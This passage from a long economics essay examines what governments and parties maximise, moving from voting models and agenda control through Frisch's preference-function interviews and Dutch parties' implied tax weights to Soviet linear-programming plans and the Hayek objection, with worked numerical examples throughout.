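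Winer insists that S is not a social welfare function. Its weights describe who has influence once the parties have settled on their policies, and nobody chose the weights as a judgement about whose welfare matters. Policies can also change the weights. Winer's example is Margaret Thatcher's sale of public housing to its tenants, which was meant to turn new homeowners into Conservative voters. A government that acts this way changes the objective through its choices, so it isn't simply maximising a fixed one.

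If campaign spending only helps people learn what the parties offer, the efficiency result still holds. But if spending wins votes in other ways, such as by misleading people, parties will sacrifice some of the voters' welfare to please donors. The outcome may then be worse for every voter than a policy the parties could have offered. Winer thinks the difficulty of telling information from manipulation is a reason for laws that limit campaign money and make it more equal.

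### Wittman's claim that democracies are efficient

The economist Donald Wittman went much further than these models. In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), he argued that "democratic markets work as well as economic markets". Many economists at the time believed that markets usually work and that governments usually fail, because voters are ignorant, politicians serve themselves and small lobbies defeat the wider public. In lecture notes on the debate, Caplan reports Wittman's reply that such theories depend on extreme voter stupidity, a serious lack of competition or excessive negotiation costs.

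Wittman argued that voters don't need to study every policy, because a party's name tells them roughly what they will get, as the name of a restaurant chain does. He also argued that rival politicians gain by exposing each other's failures, that people discount what they hear from sources they know to be biased, and that the mistakes of uninformed voters tend to cancel out.

The last step is the weakest, because mistakes cancel only if voters are about as likely to err in one direction as in the other. In *From Friedman to Wittman*, Caplan cites a large body of evidence that people's beliefs about politically relevant subjects, especially economics, are systematically biased. If most voters overestimate the benefits of tariffs, competition will reward the party that offers tariffs. The parties would then be maximising support from voters who are wrong about what will help them.

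Boudreaux accepts half of Wittman's argument: if a government is going to do something, no politician gains by doing it wastefully. But this doesn't show that the government is doing the right things, or the right amount of them. A council can build a road at the lowest possible cost when the town would have been much better off with a clinic.

*Civic Religion Revisited*, a hostile Mises Daily review of Wittman's later book, asks what democracy is supposed to be efficient compared with, and complains that Wittman never says what evidence would count against him. For example, Wittman defended actual policies by observing that some people think foreign aid is too high and others think it is too low, so at least half of these critics must be wrong. That is true, but aid could still be at the wrong level, and the argument doesn't help with policies such as rent control, where economists' criticisms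 mostly agree.

Winer's work on taxes shows how hard it is to test Wittman's claim that political competition makes policy efficient. Suppose an extra dollar of tax reduces one group's welfare much more than another's. An economist would normally call this tax system badly designed, but it could also be an efficient way of favouring the group with more influence, and the tax figures alone don't show which. If any apparent waste may be a hidden favour to someone, the efficiency claim is compatible with almost any policy. Wittman's argument is most useful as a challenge to explain why competition hasn't removed a particular failure, and biased beliefs are often a good explanation.

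### From any plan to any other

The median voter theorem assumes that the options lie along a single line. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cara must set two budgets, one for schools and one for roads. Their favourite plans, written as (schools, roads) in millions, are (20, 20) for Ana, (30, 20) for Ben and (20, 30) for Cara. Of any two plans, each person prefers the one closer to their favourite in straight-line distance.

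The town starts with a sensible compromise of (23, 23). A chair who knows everyone's preferences proposes one alternative at a time, and the winner of each vote becomes the new plan:

| Plan (schools, roads) | Distance from Ana's favourite | Distance from Ben's | Distance from Cara's | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (23, 23) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting plan |
| (26, 26) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Ben and Cara |
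| (26, 15) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Ana and Ben |
| (34, 23) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | Ben and Cara |
| (7, 23) | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | Ana and Cara |

After four votes, the town spends 7 million on schools, although nobody wanted less than 20 million. All three residents prefer the original plan to this one, even though a majority voted for each change.

To find each proposal, the chair starts by reflecting the current plan in the line through two voters' favourites. Ana's and Ben's favourites both lie on the line where road spending is 20, so the plan (26, 26) and its reflection, (26, 14), are equally far from Ana's favourite and equally far from Ben's. A plan just short of the reflection, such as (26, 15), is slightly better for both of them than (26, 26). The chair can repeat this with a different pair of voters each time and move the town's plan as far out as desired.

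McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who prefer whichever plan is closer to their favourite. He proved that when plans differ on two or more dimensions, either some plan is unbeaten by any other or a chain of majority votes leads from any plan to any other. Such chains are the normal case, because an unbeaten plan requires the voters' favourites to balance almost perfectly around it. With three voters, for example, all three favourites would have to lie on one straight line. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

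Downs's two parties have the same problem, because whatever one promises, the other can find a promise that beats it. Majority votes can also lead back to the starting plan, so no objective function can match the majority's choices. The Coughlin and Nitzan model avoids these problems because a small change in a promise changes a person's support only slightly, so the parties can trade off a large loss to one voter against small gains to others.

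### Why legislatures look more stable

As McMurray notes, the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1981 that this instability is not evident in practice. Legislatures keep the same tax laws for years, partly because chairs have much less power than the example suggests.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measure how far the voters are from having an unbeaten plan. A median line has at most half of the voters' favourite plans on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and if it shrinks to a point, that point is unbeaten. A single vote can increase the plan's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the example the radius is about 2.9 million, so the limit is about 5.9 million per vote.

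Moving towards the centre takes at most two votes, but moving far out takes many, with proposals that swing widely from one side to the other. A rule against large changes makes it harder still. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters. A chair with limited time then gains little from being able, in principle, to reach any plan.

Procedure restricts the chair further. Many parliaments set the surviving proposal against the existing law in the last vote. The plan (7, 23) would then lose unanimously to (23, 23). If the chair must announce the order of votes in advance, members can also look ahead. Ben and Cara gain from the first change in the table, but they would reject it if they saw where it led.

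Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, studied legislatures that vote on one dimension at a time. Suppose one committee handles schools and another roads, and nobody may amend both budgets at once. The three favourites for schools are 20, 30 and 20, so the median is 20, and the median for roads is also 20. The town adopts (20, 20), and no majority will change either budget alone. Ben and Cara would both prefer (24, 24), but the rules don't let them propose it. Shepsle and Barry Weingast called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium. Committees can also protect the existing law by refusing to send a bill to the full chamber, even if most members want it passed.

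The rules then help to determine what the legislature maximises. Suppose the town votes first on total spending and then on how much more to spend on schools than on roads. The residents' favourite totals are 40, 50 and 50 million, and their favourite differences are 0, 10 and −10 million. The medians are 50 million and 0, so the town spends 25 million on schools and 25 million on roads. This is 10 million more in total than before, although the residents and their preferences are the same.

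Both results solve an optimisation problem by minimising the total distance from residents' favourites, but they measure distance differently. The first adds the gap in school spending to the gap in road spending. The second adds the gap in total spending to the gap in the difference between school and road spending. Nothing in the residents' preferences makes one measure better than the other, and whoever divides the work between committees in effect chooses between them.

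William Riker replied that this only moves the instability to the choice of rules, because legislators vote on those too. Ben and Cara, who lose under the first arrangement, have a reason to demand the second. That is a fair objection to calling the outcome the will of the majority. It is weaker as a prediction that the rules will be unstable, because changing a rule affects many future decisions, and members who would gain on this budget may fear losing on the next.

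### Whose preferences policy follows

The models suggest different objectives, and so different answers about whose opinions should predict policy. If Downs is right, the median voter's opinions should predict it. If some people have more influence than others, their opinions should predict it better.

The best-known test is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They also estimated support among people with middle and high incomes and recorded where the main interest groups stood. In a statistical model that included all these preferences, affluent people and business groups had substantial influence. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies* quotes the finding that average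 citizens had a "near-zero, statistically non-significant impact". The Systemic Justice Project (2014) reports that a proposal with strong support among the affluent had a 45% chance of adoption, compared with about 18% for one that most of them opposed.

Critics including Bashir (2015) think that Gilens and Page overstated the gap. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) calculated that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and that the affluent side won only 53% of the time when they disagreed. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want even if policy doesn't respond to them. But counting majorities treats 51% support like 90% support, so it misses some of what the statistical model measures. Bowman (2020) compared many ways of analysing the question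 and still found that the preferences of the wealthy significantly affected whether proposals were adopted, while those of the middle class and the poor did not have the same effect.

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compared survey responses from about two million people with what happened to roughly 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries over nearly 40 years. Governments were more likely to adopt proposals supported by the richest fifth than those supported by the poorest fifth, with everyone else in between, but the gap was fairly small. It was not consistently larger where incomes were more unequal, campaign finance was less regulated, unions were weaker or fewer people voted, although researchers often propose these as explanations. The study measures how well opinion and policy match, and can't show that one caused the other.

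Policy can match the preferences of the rich better than those of the poor without contradicting the median voter theorem, since neither group is in the middle. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) explains that testing the theorem requires comparing the affluent with the middle. It pools data from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and finds that in all four countries policy matched the preferences of affluent citizens much better than those of low- or middle-income citizens. These countries have much less private money in politics than the United States, so campaign donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

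Käppner, Joosten and colleagues reach a different result for redistribution. They combined surveys from more than 50 countries over four decades. For the richer countries, they compared people's preferences with welfare benefits, social spending and the amount that taxes and transfers redistribute. Policy seemed to respond somewhat less to the poor, but they found no systematic bias towards the affluent over people on middle incomes. The results may differ because the studies measure policy differently. A study of separate proposals gives a minor regulation the same weight as a pension reform, whereas total social spending mostly reflects the largest programmes.

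This is poor evidence that governments maximise the median voter's welfare, but it doesn't show that they maximise anyone else's. In the American data, most proposals with strong support among the affluent still failed. The United States has many points at which a committee, a chamber or a president can stop a bill, so what becomes law depends heavily on existing law. The surveys also cover only proposals prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, so they can't measure the influence of people who keep an idea from being discussed.

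## Writing down what a government or party wants

Election results and adopted policies are only indirect evidence of what a government wants. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch thought that an expert could learn more by asking politicians. Frisch helped found the Econometric Society in 1930 (Bjerkholt, *Ragnar Frisch (1895-1973)*) and shared the first Nobel prize in economics with Jan Tinbergen in 1969. He spent much of his later career trying to turn politicians' aims into a formula that a computer could maximise.

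Frisch called the formula a preference function. It belongs to whoever makes the decisions, "a junta of powerful men or a democratic parliament", and a single party can have one too. He distinguished it from the welfare functions of economic theory, which are meant to measure what is good for society. A plan that maximises a junta's preference function is best by the junta's standards but may be terrible for everyone else. Frisch could therefore defend the procedural claim, that governments should state an objective and solve for it, without defending any particular objective.

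### The interview

Frisch described his method in *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences*, a Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings lecture from the early 1970s. The expert drafts a preference function from general knowledge of the country's politics, then improves it by interviewing politicians. The expert combines the function with a model of the economy, computes the best plan and shows it to the politicians. If they dislike parts of the plan, the expert adjusts the function and computes again. This continues until the politicians accept a plan or the expert has to tell them, politely, that they can't have everything they insist on.

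The interview covers things that people can judge without knowing any economics, such as unemployment and prices. The expert gives each one a range with a better end and a worse end. In each question, the politician compares two packages and says only which is better or that they are equally good.

Suppose unemployment can range from 10,000 to 23,000 people and economic growth from 2% to 6%. The package on the right always has 23,000 unemployed and 6% growth. The package on the left always has 2% growth, and the expert changes only its unemployment figure. An imaginary politician might answer as follows:

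| Question | Unemployed in the left package | Preferred package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Left |
| 2 | 23,000 | Right |
| 3 | 16,500 | Right |
| 4 | 13,250 | Left |
| 5 | 14,875 | Right |
| 6 | 14,063 | Neither |

The expert can skip the second question, because its two packages have the same unemployment and the right-hand one has more growth. After that, the expert sets each new figure halfway between the last one and the most recent one that got the opposite answer, so every answer halves the remaining interval. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they approach the point of indifference, and suggested that interviewers could time them with a stopwatch.

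This politician would accept about 9,000 more unemployed people in return for four more percentage points of growth, or about 2,250 people per point. If that rate is the same everywhere, the preference function is

P = growth − unemployed/2,250

Suppose the model finds only two feasible plans. One has 12,000 unemployed and 3% growth, and scores about −2.3. The other has 18,000 unemployed and 5% growth, and scores −3. The computer recommends the first. If the politician says its growth is too low, the expert has to give growth more weight, and any rate above 3,000 people per point gives the second plan the higher score.

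After such a revision, the formula can't be an independent reason for choosing the second plan, because the expert changed it to get that result. The formula can still be useful for later decisions. A politician who has accepted more than 3,000 extra unemployed people for a point of growth can be asked to explain why the next budget gives growth a much lower value.

### An official's preferences

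In October 1970 Frisch tried the interview on a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The transcript from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings gives some of the results. The official listed 17 concerns, and they chose five for the experiment: unemployment, growth, income differences between regions, consumer prices and the trade balance. The ranges for unemployment and growth were those in the example above.

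Five variables make ten pairs, but the interviewer only needs to ask about four well-chosen ones. If the interviewer knows how the official trades unemployment against growth, and growth against regional inequality, multiplying the two ratios gives the trade-off between unemployment and regional inequality. Frisch checked this by asking about the third pair directly. The direct answers gave a ratio of 0.675, and the calculation gave about 0.72. He considered the agreement fairly good for so few questions.

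In another answer, which looked absurd, the official seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch attributed this to the huge trade deficit in the packages at the point of indifference, which had alarmed the official. Someone facing a deficit that large may well give up a lot of growth to reduce it, but would not give up as much when trade was nearly balanced. Frisch had assumed constant weights for simplicity, knowing that this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. A more flexible formula would let the weights change with the situation, but estimating it would take more questions.

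### Choosing as if from Santa Claus

Frisch told the people he interviewed to answer in the "Santa Claus sense", as if they could have either package without asking what policies would produce it. Otherwise, an official might reject low unemployment because they believe it causes inflation, and the answer would mix a preference with a forecast. In the notation f(x) = v(m(x)), the interview is meant to find v, which gives the worth of an outcome, and the economist's model supplies m, which gives the outcome of each policy x.

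Frisch used this division of labour to answer an objection from the French economist Maurice Allais, who doubted that politicians could put numbers on these variables, since they don't know econometrics. Frisch replied in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that this was why the interview used the Santa Claus form. A minister can say which combination of unemployment and prices is better without knowing how unemployment affects prices.

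The reply works well for unemployment and prices, but less well when people care how a result comes about. A government could reduce unemployment by training people or by conscripting them into the army. If the packages give only the number of unemployed, the two policies rank equally in the interview. The expert could add a variable for conscription, but would have to know beforehand that it mattered.

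Allais also objected to letting the political authorities decide what society's preferences are. Frisch answered that nobody had invented other machinery for steering an economy, and that he took the existence of some political authority as given. That is a reasonable starting point for an adviser, but it means that the optimum is only as good as the authority's aims, and that the adviser's calculation gives citizens no reason to accept those aims.

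### A parliament that debates weights

Frisch wanted each party to publish the consequences of its own function, so that it would have to admit what its promises implied. Parliament would then negotiate a single function for the country. He thought members should spend most of their time on this compromise and its consequences, and called the usual practice of debating one measure at a time "prehistoric".

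A parliament that votes separately on a hospital, a tax cut and a road can easily end up with inconsistent priorities, and a common function would expose them. But Frisch's plan doesn't avoid the difficulties of majority voting. If the function includes only unemployment and growth, members need to agree on just one rate at which to trade one for the other, and they can settle on the median member's preferred rate. With five variables, they need to agree on four such rates, and majorities can keep replacing one compromise with another, as they could with the town's budgets for schools and roads.

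Members would also vote for weights based on the results they expected. A member from a fishing district who wants a new harbour would do best to find out what weight on regional inequality would get it built and argue for that. A parliament could still reach a compromise by bargaining, as Frisch hoped, but its function would record the terms of the bargain, and there might be no earlier preference for it to measure.

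### What Norway used

Norway was the country most likely to adopt Frisch's method. He had taught a generation of its economists, and by the end of 1962 economists held four of the seven top posts in the finance ministry. Soon after the war, his system of accounting concepts had helped the government draw up a national budget, which forecast production, consumption and investment for the whole economy.

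Petter Jakob Bjerve, who had worked with Frisch, assessed the results at a symposium for the centenary of Frisch's birth. *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway* (Bjerve, 1995) concludes that Frisch had a large influence through his students and his accounting system, but that planners made no use of the interviews and did not directly use any of the large models he built himself. The data were part of the problem, because Frisch guessed many of the figures and cared more about completing a model than about its accuracy.

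The planners used a different model, MODIS, which the country's statistics office built with his encouragement. From the 1961 national budget onwards, it calculated how given levels of exports, investment and public spending would affect production, imports and consumption. MODIS had no preference function, so economists worked out the consequences and left politicians to decide which they preferred.

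Bjerve calls the attempt to construct numerical welfare functions "far too ambitious" and thinks Frisch had too simple a view of party policy. Frisch never gave up the attempt. In a 1970 radio broadcast, he insisted that advanced planning would be severely limited without such functions.

No parliament adopted a preference function, so Norway's experience cannot show what would happen if one did. It does suggest that politicians saw little to gain from such a function, even when they trusted economists and wanted to plan. If a party publishes how many jobs it would give up for a point of growth, its opponents can use the figure against it in a campaign. A minister can use a model that only calculates consequences without disclosing any such trade-off.

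### Targets and losses

In Tinbergen's *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), politicians only have to name targets, such as a level of employment and a trade balance. The economist then works out how to reach them with the instruments the government controls, such as public spending and the exchange rate. If the relationships between instruments and targets are linear, this means solving a set of equations, and in general there must be at least as many independent instruments as targets.

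Suppose a government wants 6,000 fewer unemployed people and no change in the trade balance. Each extra billion of public spending cuts unemployment by 2,000 but worsens the trade balance by 200 million, because people spend some of the money on imports. Each 1% devaluation of the currency cuts unemployment by 1,000 and improves the trade balance by 200 million. With s billion of spending and a devaluation of d%, the government needs

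2s + d = 6 and −2s + 2d = 0

The solution is s = 2 and d = 2. Both targets are met exactly, so nobody has to say which matters more.

The instruments have to be independent as well as numerous. A tax cut would not help if it were the government's only other instrument and affected unemployment and trade in the same proportions as public spending. Using public spending alone, the government could reach the unemployment target with 3 billion, but the trade balance would worsen by 600 million.

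In the 1950s, when Norway was relaxing its controls on imports and investment, Frisch objected that removing a policy instrument can never raise the maximum a government can achieve. This is true of any maximisation problem, but applying it to Norway requires assuming that the government would use the controls to maximise the right objective and that the model includes any harm they do.

He also thought that setting targets was a primitive way to plan, as Bjerve reports. A target gives no guidance when it is out of reach. The Dutch economist Henri Theil dealt with this by measuring the gap between each result and its target, squaring it, then weighting the squares and adding them up. The government then makes this total, called a quadratic loss, as small as possible.

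If spending is the only instrument in the example, s billion leaves unemployment 6 − 2s thousand above its target and worsens the trade balance by 2s hundred million. The loss is

L = (6 − 2s)² + w(2s)²

where w is the weight on the trade balance. If w = 1, the best choice is to spend 1.5 billion, which cuts unemployment by 3,000 and worsens the trade balance by 300 million. If w = 2, it is to spend 1 billion, and the two figures fall to 2,000 and 200 million. The weight that Tinbergen's government could do without is back, because it can no longer meet both targets.

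Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total, which is often sensible. It also makes the best policy easy to compute. When the model is linear and the only uncertainty is about random shocks that policy doesn't affect, the government can plan as if the average forecast were certain. But the formula treats unemployment 1,000 below its target as badly as unemployment 1,000 above it. A minister who would welcome the lower figure should choose a more ambitious target or a different formula. Economists still use quadratic losses to describe central banks, which usually want inflation neither above nor below its target.

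### Working backwards from a tax plan

Politicians may not know their own weights, or may not want to reveal them. Another approach is to start with a policy they have proposed, assume it is the best one by their own standards, and calculate what those standards must be. Joe Biden expressed the idea as a candidate in 2008: "Show me your budget, and I will tell you what you value." François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro pioneered this approach for income tax, where economists call it the inverse optimal-tax method.

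The method works because giving someone a euro through the tax system may cost the government more or less than a euro. Suppose a government wants to give one euro to each of 1,000 people who earn about €30,000, and to nobody else. It can lower the tax rate on earnings just below that level and raise it just above, so that people with higher incomes pay the same total tax as before. The lower rate encourages some people to earn more, which brings in €100 of extra tax, but the higher rate leads others to earn less, which loses €300 of tax. The gift therefore costs 1,000 − 100 + 300 = €1,200, or €1.20 per person.

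If the government valued a euro for these people at more than €1.20 of public money, it should give them more, and if it valued it at less, it should give them less. So if its tax system is already the best one by its own standards, it must value a euro for them at exactly €1.20. The welfare weight of this group is therefore 1.2.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, derive a formula that does this for every income. In a simplified form it is

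g = 1 + e·h·T′/(1 − T′) + e·z·T″/(1 − T′)²

Here g is the weight on an extra euro for someone who earns z. T′ is the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra euro of earnings that the person loses through higher taxes and lower benefits, and T″ is how fast that rate rises with income. The number e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax, and h is the percentage change in total earnings between one income level and a level 1% higher, so it depends on how many people earn each amount. If the marginal tax rate were zero at every income, every weight would be 1.

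At the top of the income scale, the marginal rate is roughly constant, so the last term disappears. The number of people falls steadily as income rises, and h is about −3 in the Netherlands. If e is 0.25, a top rate of 50% implies a weight of 1 − 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and a top rate of 60% implies 1 − 3 × 0.25 × 1.5, or about −0.13. The weight reaches zero at about 57%, the rate that raises the most revenue. A rate above that hurts the rich and brings in less money, so it looks as though the government is willing to give up revenue to make them worse off.

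That conclusion depends heavily on e. If people respond only half as strongly to tax, the same 60% rate implies a weight of about 0.44. A party that seems hostile to the rich may instead expect them to keep working as much as before. The method can identify a party's values only if the analyst knows what the party believes about the effects of its policy.

### What Dutch manifestos imply

The Netherlands is an unusually good place to try this. Since 1986 its official economic forecaster, the CPB, has analysed the parties' election programmes before every national election. The major parties voluntarily submit detailed plans, and the CPB uses the same models to calculate the effects of each. The parties largely accept its estimates of how people respond to taxes, so Jacobs and colleagues could reasonably treat those estimates as the parties' own beliefs. The plans also matter after the election,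 since 92% of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012–2017 had already appeared in the parties' programmes.

Jacobs and colleagues studied the programmes of four parties at the 2002 election: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They used data on the earnings of 29,229 employees to calculate the marginal tax rates each party's plan would produce by 2006, then solved for the weights that would make each plan optimal. They call these "political weights" because the weights may reflect a party's electoral strategy as well as its views on fairness.

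In the existing tax system, the weights rise from the lowest earners up to about the 25th percentile of earnings. They stay high until around the middle of the distribution, at roughly €30,000, and then fall sharply to slightly below zero for the highest earners. People without work get only slightly more weight than the working poor. All four parties' plans imply the same broad pattern:

| Party | Main difference from the existing weights | Change in the variance of the weights |
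|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party | More weight on people without work and on incomes near the middle, less on the rich | 14% |
| Labour Party | Less weight on the rich | 2–3% |
| Christian Democrats | Less weight on the middle | 5% |
| VVD | Slightly less weight on the middle, more on the rich | 2–3% |

The variance measures how widely the weights are spread, and the percentages show how much it changes relative to the variance of the existing weights. As expected, the left gives more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right does. But these differences are small compared with what the parties have in common. Every party gives more weight to middle incomes than to the working poor, gives almost none to the rich, and stays close to the status quo.

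The high weights in the middle remain when Jacobs and colleagues raise or lower all the assumed responses to tax by half, and when they study single people, parents and couples separately. The negative weights at the top disappear if people respond less to tax than assumed.

### Goals, votes or a wrong assumption

The Socialist Party probably doesn't think that a euro matters more to someone on a middle income than to someone poor. Jacobs and colleagues think politics is the most likely explanation. Middle-income voters are numerous, so parties that compete for votes have good reason to favour them. Parties that expect to govern in a coalition may also avoid proposals their future partners would reject, which would keep their proposals close to the status quo. Middle-income groups may also be strong enough to block reforms that would cost them money.

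Some parties may also have goals that the formula leaves out. A party that values work for its own sake, as a source of dignity or a way into society, might keep marginal tax rates low for the poorest workers. Under this method, those low rates would look like a lack of concern for the poor. Similarly, a party might tax high incomes heavily because it thinks competition for status makes people work too hard, and it would then appear to put a negative value on the welfare of the rich.

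The assumption that the parties optimise may be wrong. The Socialist Party's plan would have withdrawn a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000. The resulting jump in the marginal tax rate makes the party appear to care far more about families just below €90,000 than about those just above. A more natural explanation is that the party wanted a simple rule with a clear cut-off and didn't work out what it implied at the margin.

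The same doubt applies to the taxes a party leaves unchanged. The method treats every rate in the plan as a deliberate choice, but a party that changes only three taxes may have had no time to redesign the whole system, or have seen no point in trying. The calculated weights also depend mainly on the shape of the income distribution, which is nearly the same whichever party wins, so some of the similarity between the parties comes from the method itself.

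Almost any smooth tax schedule is optimal for some set of weights, so finding the weights is no evidence that a party was maximising anything. A better test is whether somebody could plausibly hold those weights. Jacobs and colleagues check whether the weights are positive, fall as income rises and avoid sudden jumps, as one would expect from a standard social welfare function. The Dutch weights fail at least the second of these checks for every party. This is good evidence that the parties were not maximising welfare in the usual sense, but it doesn't show what they were doing instead.

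Frisch's interview could help distinguish between the explanations. An interviewer could ask a party's leaders whether they would rather give €100 to someone who earns €15,000 or someone who earns €30,000, if the choice had no effect on votes, coalition talks or anyone's willingness to work. If they chose the person earning €30,000, the calculated weights might reflect their goals. If they chose the poorer person, the interviewer could show them their own tax plan and ask why it favours the richer one.

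## Planning a national economy as one calculation

Frisch wanted a parliament to agree on weights for a handful of goals. In the 1960s a group of Soviet economists, who became known as the optimal planners, hoped to go much further and have computers work out how much of everything the country should make, where, and from what. Ministries, planners and factory managers had always bargained over these questions, and the group wanted to replace the bargaining with the solution to an optimisation problem.

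Their tool was linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Dantzig developed it at the Pentagon, but Leonid Kantorovich had already published a 68-page booklet on it in Russian in 1939.

### Beds, stoves and the price of steel

Suppose a planner has 100 days of labour and 150 sheets of steel for making beds and stoves. A bed takes 2 days and 1 sheet, and a stove takes 1 day and 3 sheets. The planner values a bed at 4 points and a stove at 7. If x is the number of beds and y the number of stoves, the problem is:

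maximise 4x + 7y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 100, x + 3y ≤ 150, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the feasible set is a four-sided shape. Because everything is linear, at least one of its corners is a best plan, so it is enough to compare them:

| Beds | Stoves | Days of labour used | Sheets of steel used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 350 |
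| 30 | 40 | 100 | 150 | 400 |

The best plan is 30 beds and 40 stoves, which scores 400. With one more sheet of steel, the best plan would be 29.8 beds and 40.4 stoves (averaged over several months), which scores 402. Economists call this 2-point gain the shadow price of a sheet of steel. An extra day of labour would raise the score to 401, so its shadow price is 1.

Shadow prices allow people to judge part of a plan without seeing the rest. The inputs for a bed cost 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 points and those for a stove cost 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, which is what each product is worth. Koopmans (1975) explains in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* that in an optimal plan, every process in use breaks even and no available process would make a profit. Anything left over has a price of zero, and no price is negative. If an engineer designs a stove that takes 2 days and 2 sheets, its inputs cost 6 points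 and it is worth 7, so the engineer can tell that it would improve the plan without knowing anything about beds.

Kantorovich first called these prices "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". Anyone who solves the same problem gets the same prices, but the prices depend on the points the planner chose. Kantorovich often avoided choosing points by assuming a "given assortment", in which planners fix the proportions of the goods and make as many complete sets as possible. If they want one stove for every bed, labour runs out at about 33 of each and some steel is left over. The shadow price of steel so drops from 2 to zero, although the factories and their supplies haven't changed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that somebody still has to choose the proportions.

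### What the Soviet Union tried

Soviet planners had worked by hand, balancing the supply of each important good against its uses. This is hard because goods are used to make each other. Suppose users need 95 more tonnes of steel, each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for the mines. The country must then produce 100 more tonnes of steel and 50 more of coal. If a planner orders only 95 tonnes of steel and the 47.5 tonnes of coal needed to make it, the mines will take 4.75 tonnes of the steel meant for users.

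According to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), planners usually did stop there. This account by a data scientist relies on Michael Ellman's 1973 study of Soviet planning and on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's historical novel. It adds that planners often tracked only the 10,000 most important goods, so factories could stand idle for months waiting for something nobody had planned. They also grouped thousands of kinds of steel tube into a few classes measured by weight, so the totals balanced even though thin tubes were always scarce.

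The optimal planners had some success within single industries. In steel, about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers, and linear programming could assign each order to the mill best suited to it. But officials kept open cement plants that the planners had recommended closing. The planners also had to use official prices that did not reflect scarcity, so the costs they minimised were often a poor measure of the real cost of production.

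They hoped to overcome this by optimising the whole economy at once. They could choose an objective that favoured books over alcohol or gave weight to equality or the distant future, and they could add full employment as a constraint. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov instead proposed a national computer network that would gather data from enterprises and help to manage the economy directly. A character in *Red Plenty* recalls with satisfaction a calculation that Glushkov's scheme would need fifty million variables and take the best computer of the day about a hundred million years. The character's side wanted to compute only the shadow prices and let enterprises trade at them. Shalizi notes that, as far as anyone knew, finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan.

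The leadership adopted neither scheme in full, so the Soviet economy's failures are evidence against planning by hand and by bargaining. They cannot show how an economy-wide optimum would have worked. The case of the cement plants is more informative, because officials overruled a calculation even though it covered only one industry and had a fairly clear aim.

### Knowledge that no planner has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek concedes that if we had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he argues that the data for the whole society are never "given" to a single mind (quoted in Pałka, *Algorithmic Central Planning*, 2020). For example, a foreman knows which machine jams in wet weather, and a shopkeeper knows that customers will accept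 a different cloth. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, and it changes while the planners are collecting it.

Hayek thought that market prices made it unnecessary to collect such knowledge in one place. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why. The price works much like a shadow price, although nobody has calculated it by solving an optimisation problem.

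Planners also have to rely on people with reasons to mislead them. Suppose the manager of the stove factory, hoping for an easier year, reports that a stove takes 4 sheets of steel instead of 3. From that false figure, the computer correctly calculates a best plan of about 36 beds and 29 stoves, but this plan is worth only 343 points instead of 400 and leaves the factory with about 29 spare sheets. Shalizi says planners can allow for honest errors statistically if they are as likely to go one way as the other, but there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies.

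Economists have designed rules, known as Groves mechanisms, that make it in each participant's interest to report honestly by charging them for the effect of their report on everyone else. But these rules work only under restrictive assumptions about what participants want, and a manager who cares about promotion or fears punishment may not fit those assumptions.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that planners don't need to know each factory's methods. A planning board would announce prices, managers would answer with what they wanted to buy and produce, and the board would raise the price of anything in short supply. This uses local knowledge, but in the linear case the board would have to send quantities as well as prices. At the right prices, the bed and stove factories break even at any level of output, so their managers have no reason to choose 30 beds and 40 stoves over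 other amounts. If the board set the price of steel slightly too low, both managers would want to expand without limit.

People also can't report on a product that doesn't exist yet. The solution to a linear programme can include only the processes listed in it, so someone has to invent a new process before the planner can add it.

### From a thousand years to half an hour

Shalizi's essay is best known for a different objection, that the calculation would take too long. For the interior-point methods that were the fastest known for large problems, the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

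(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

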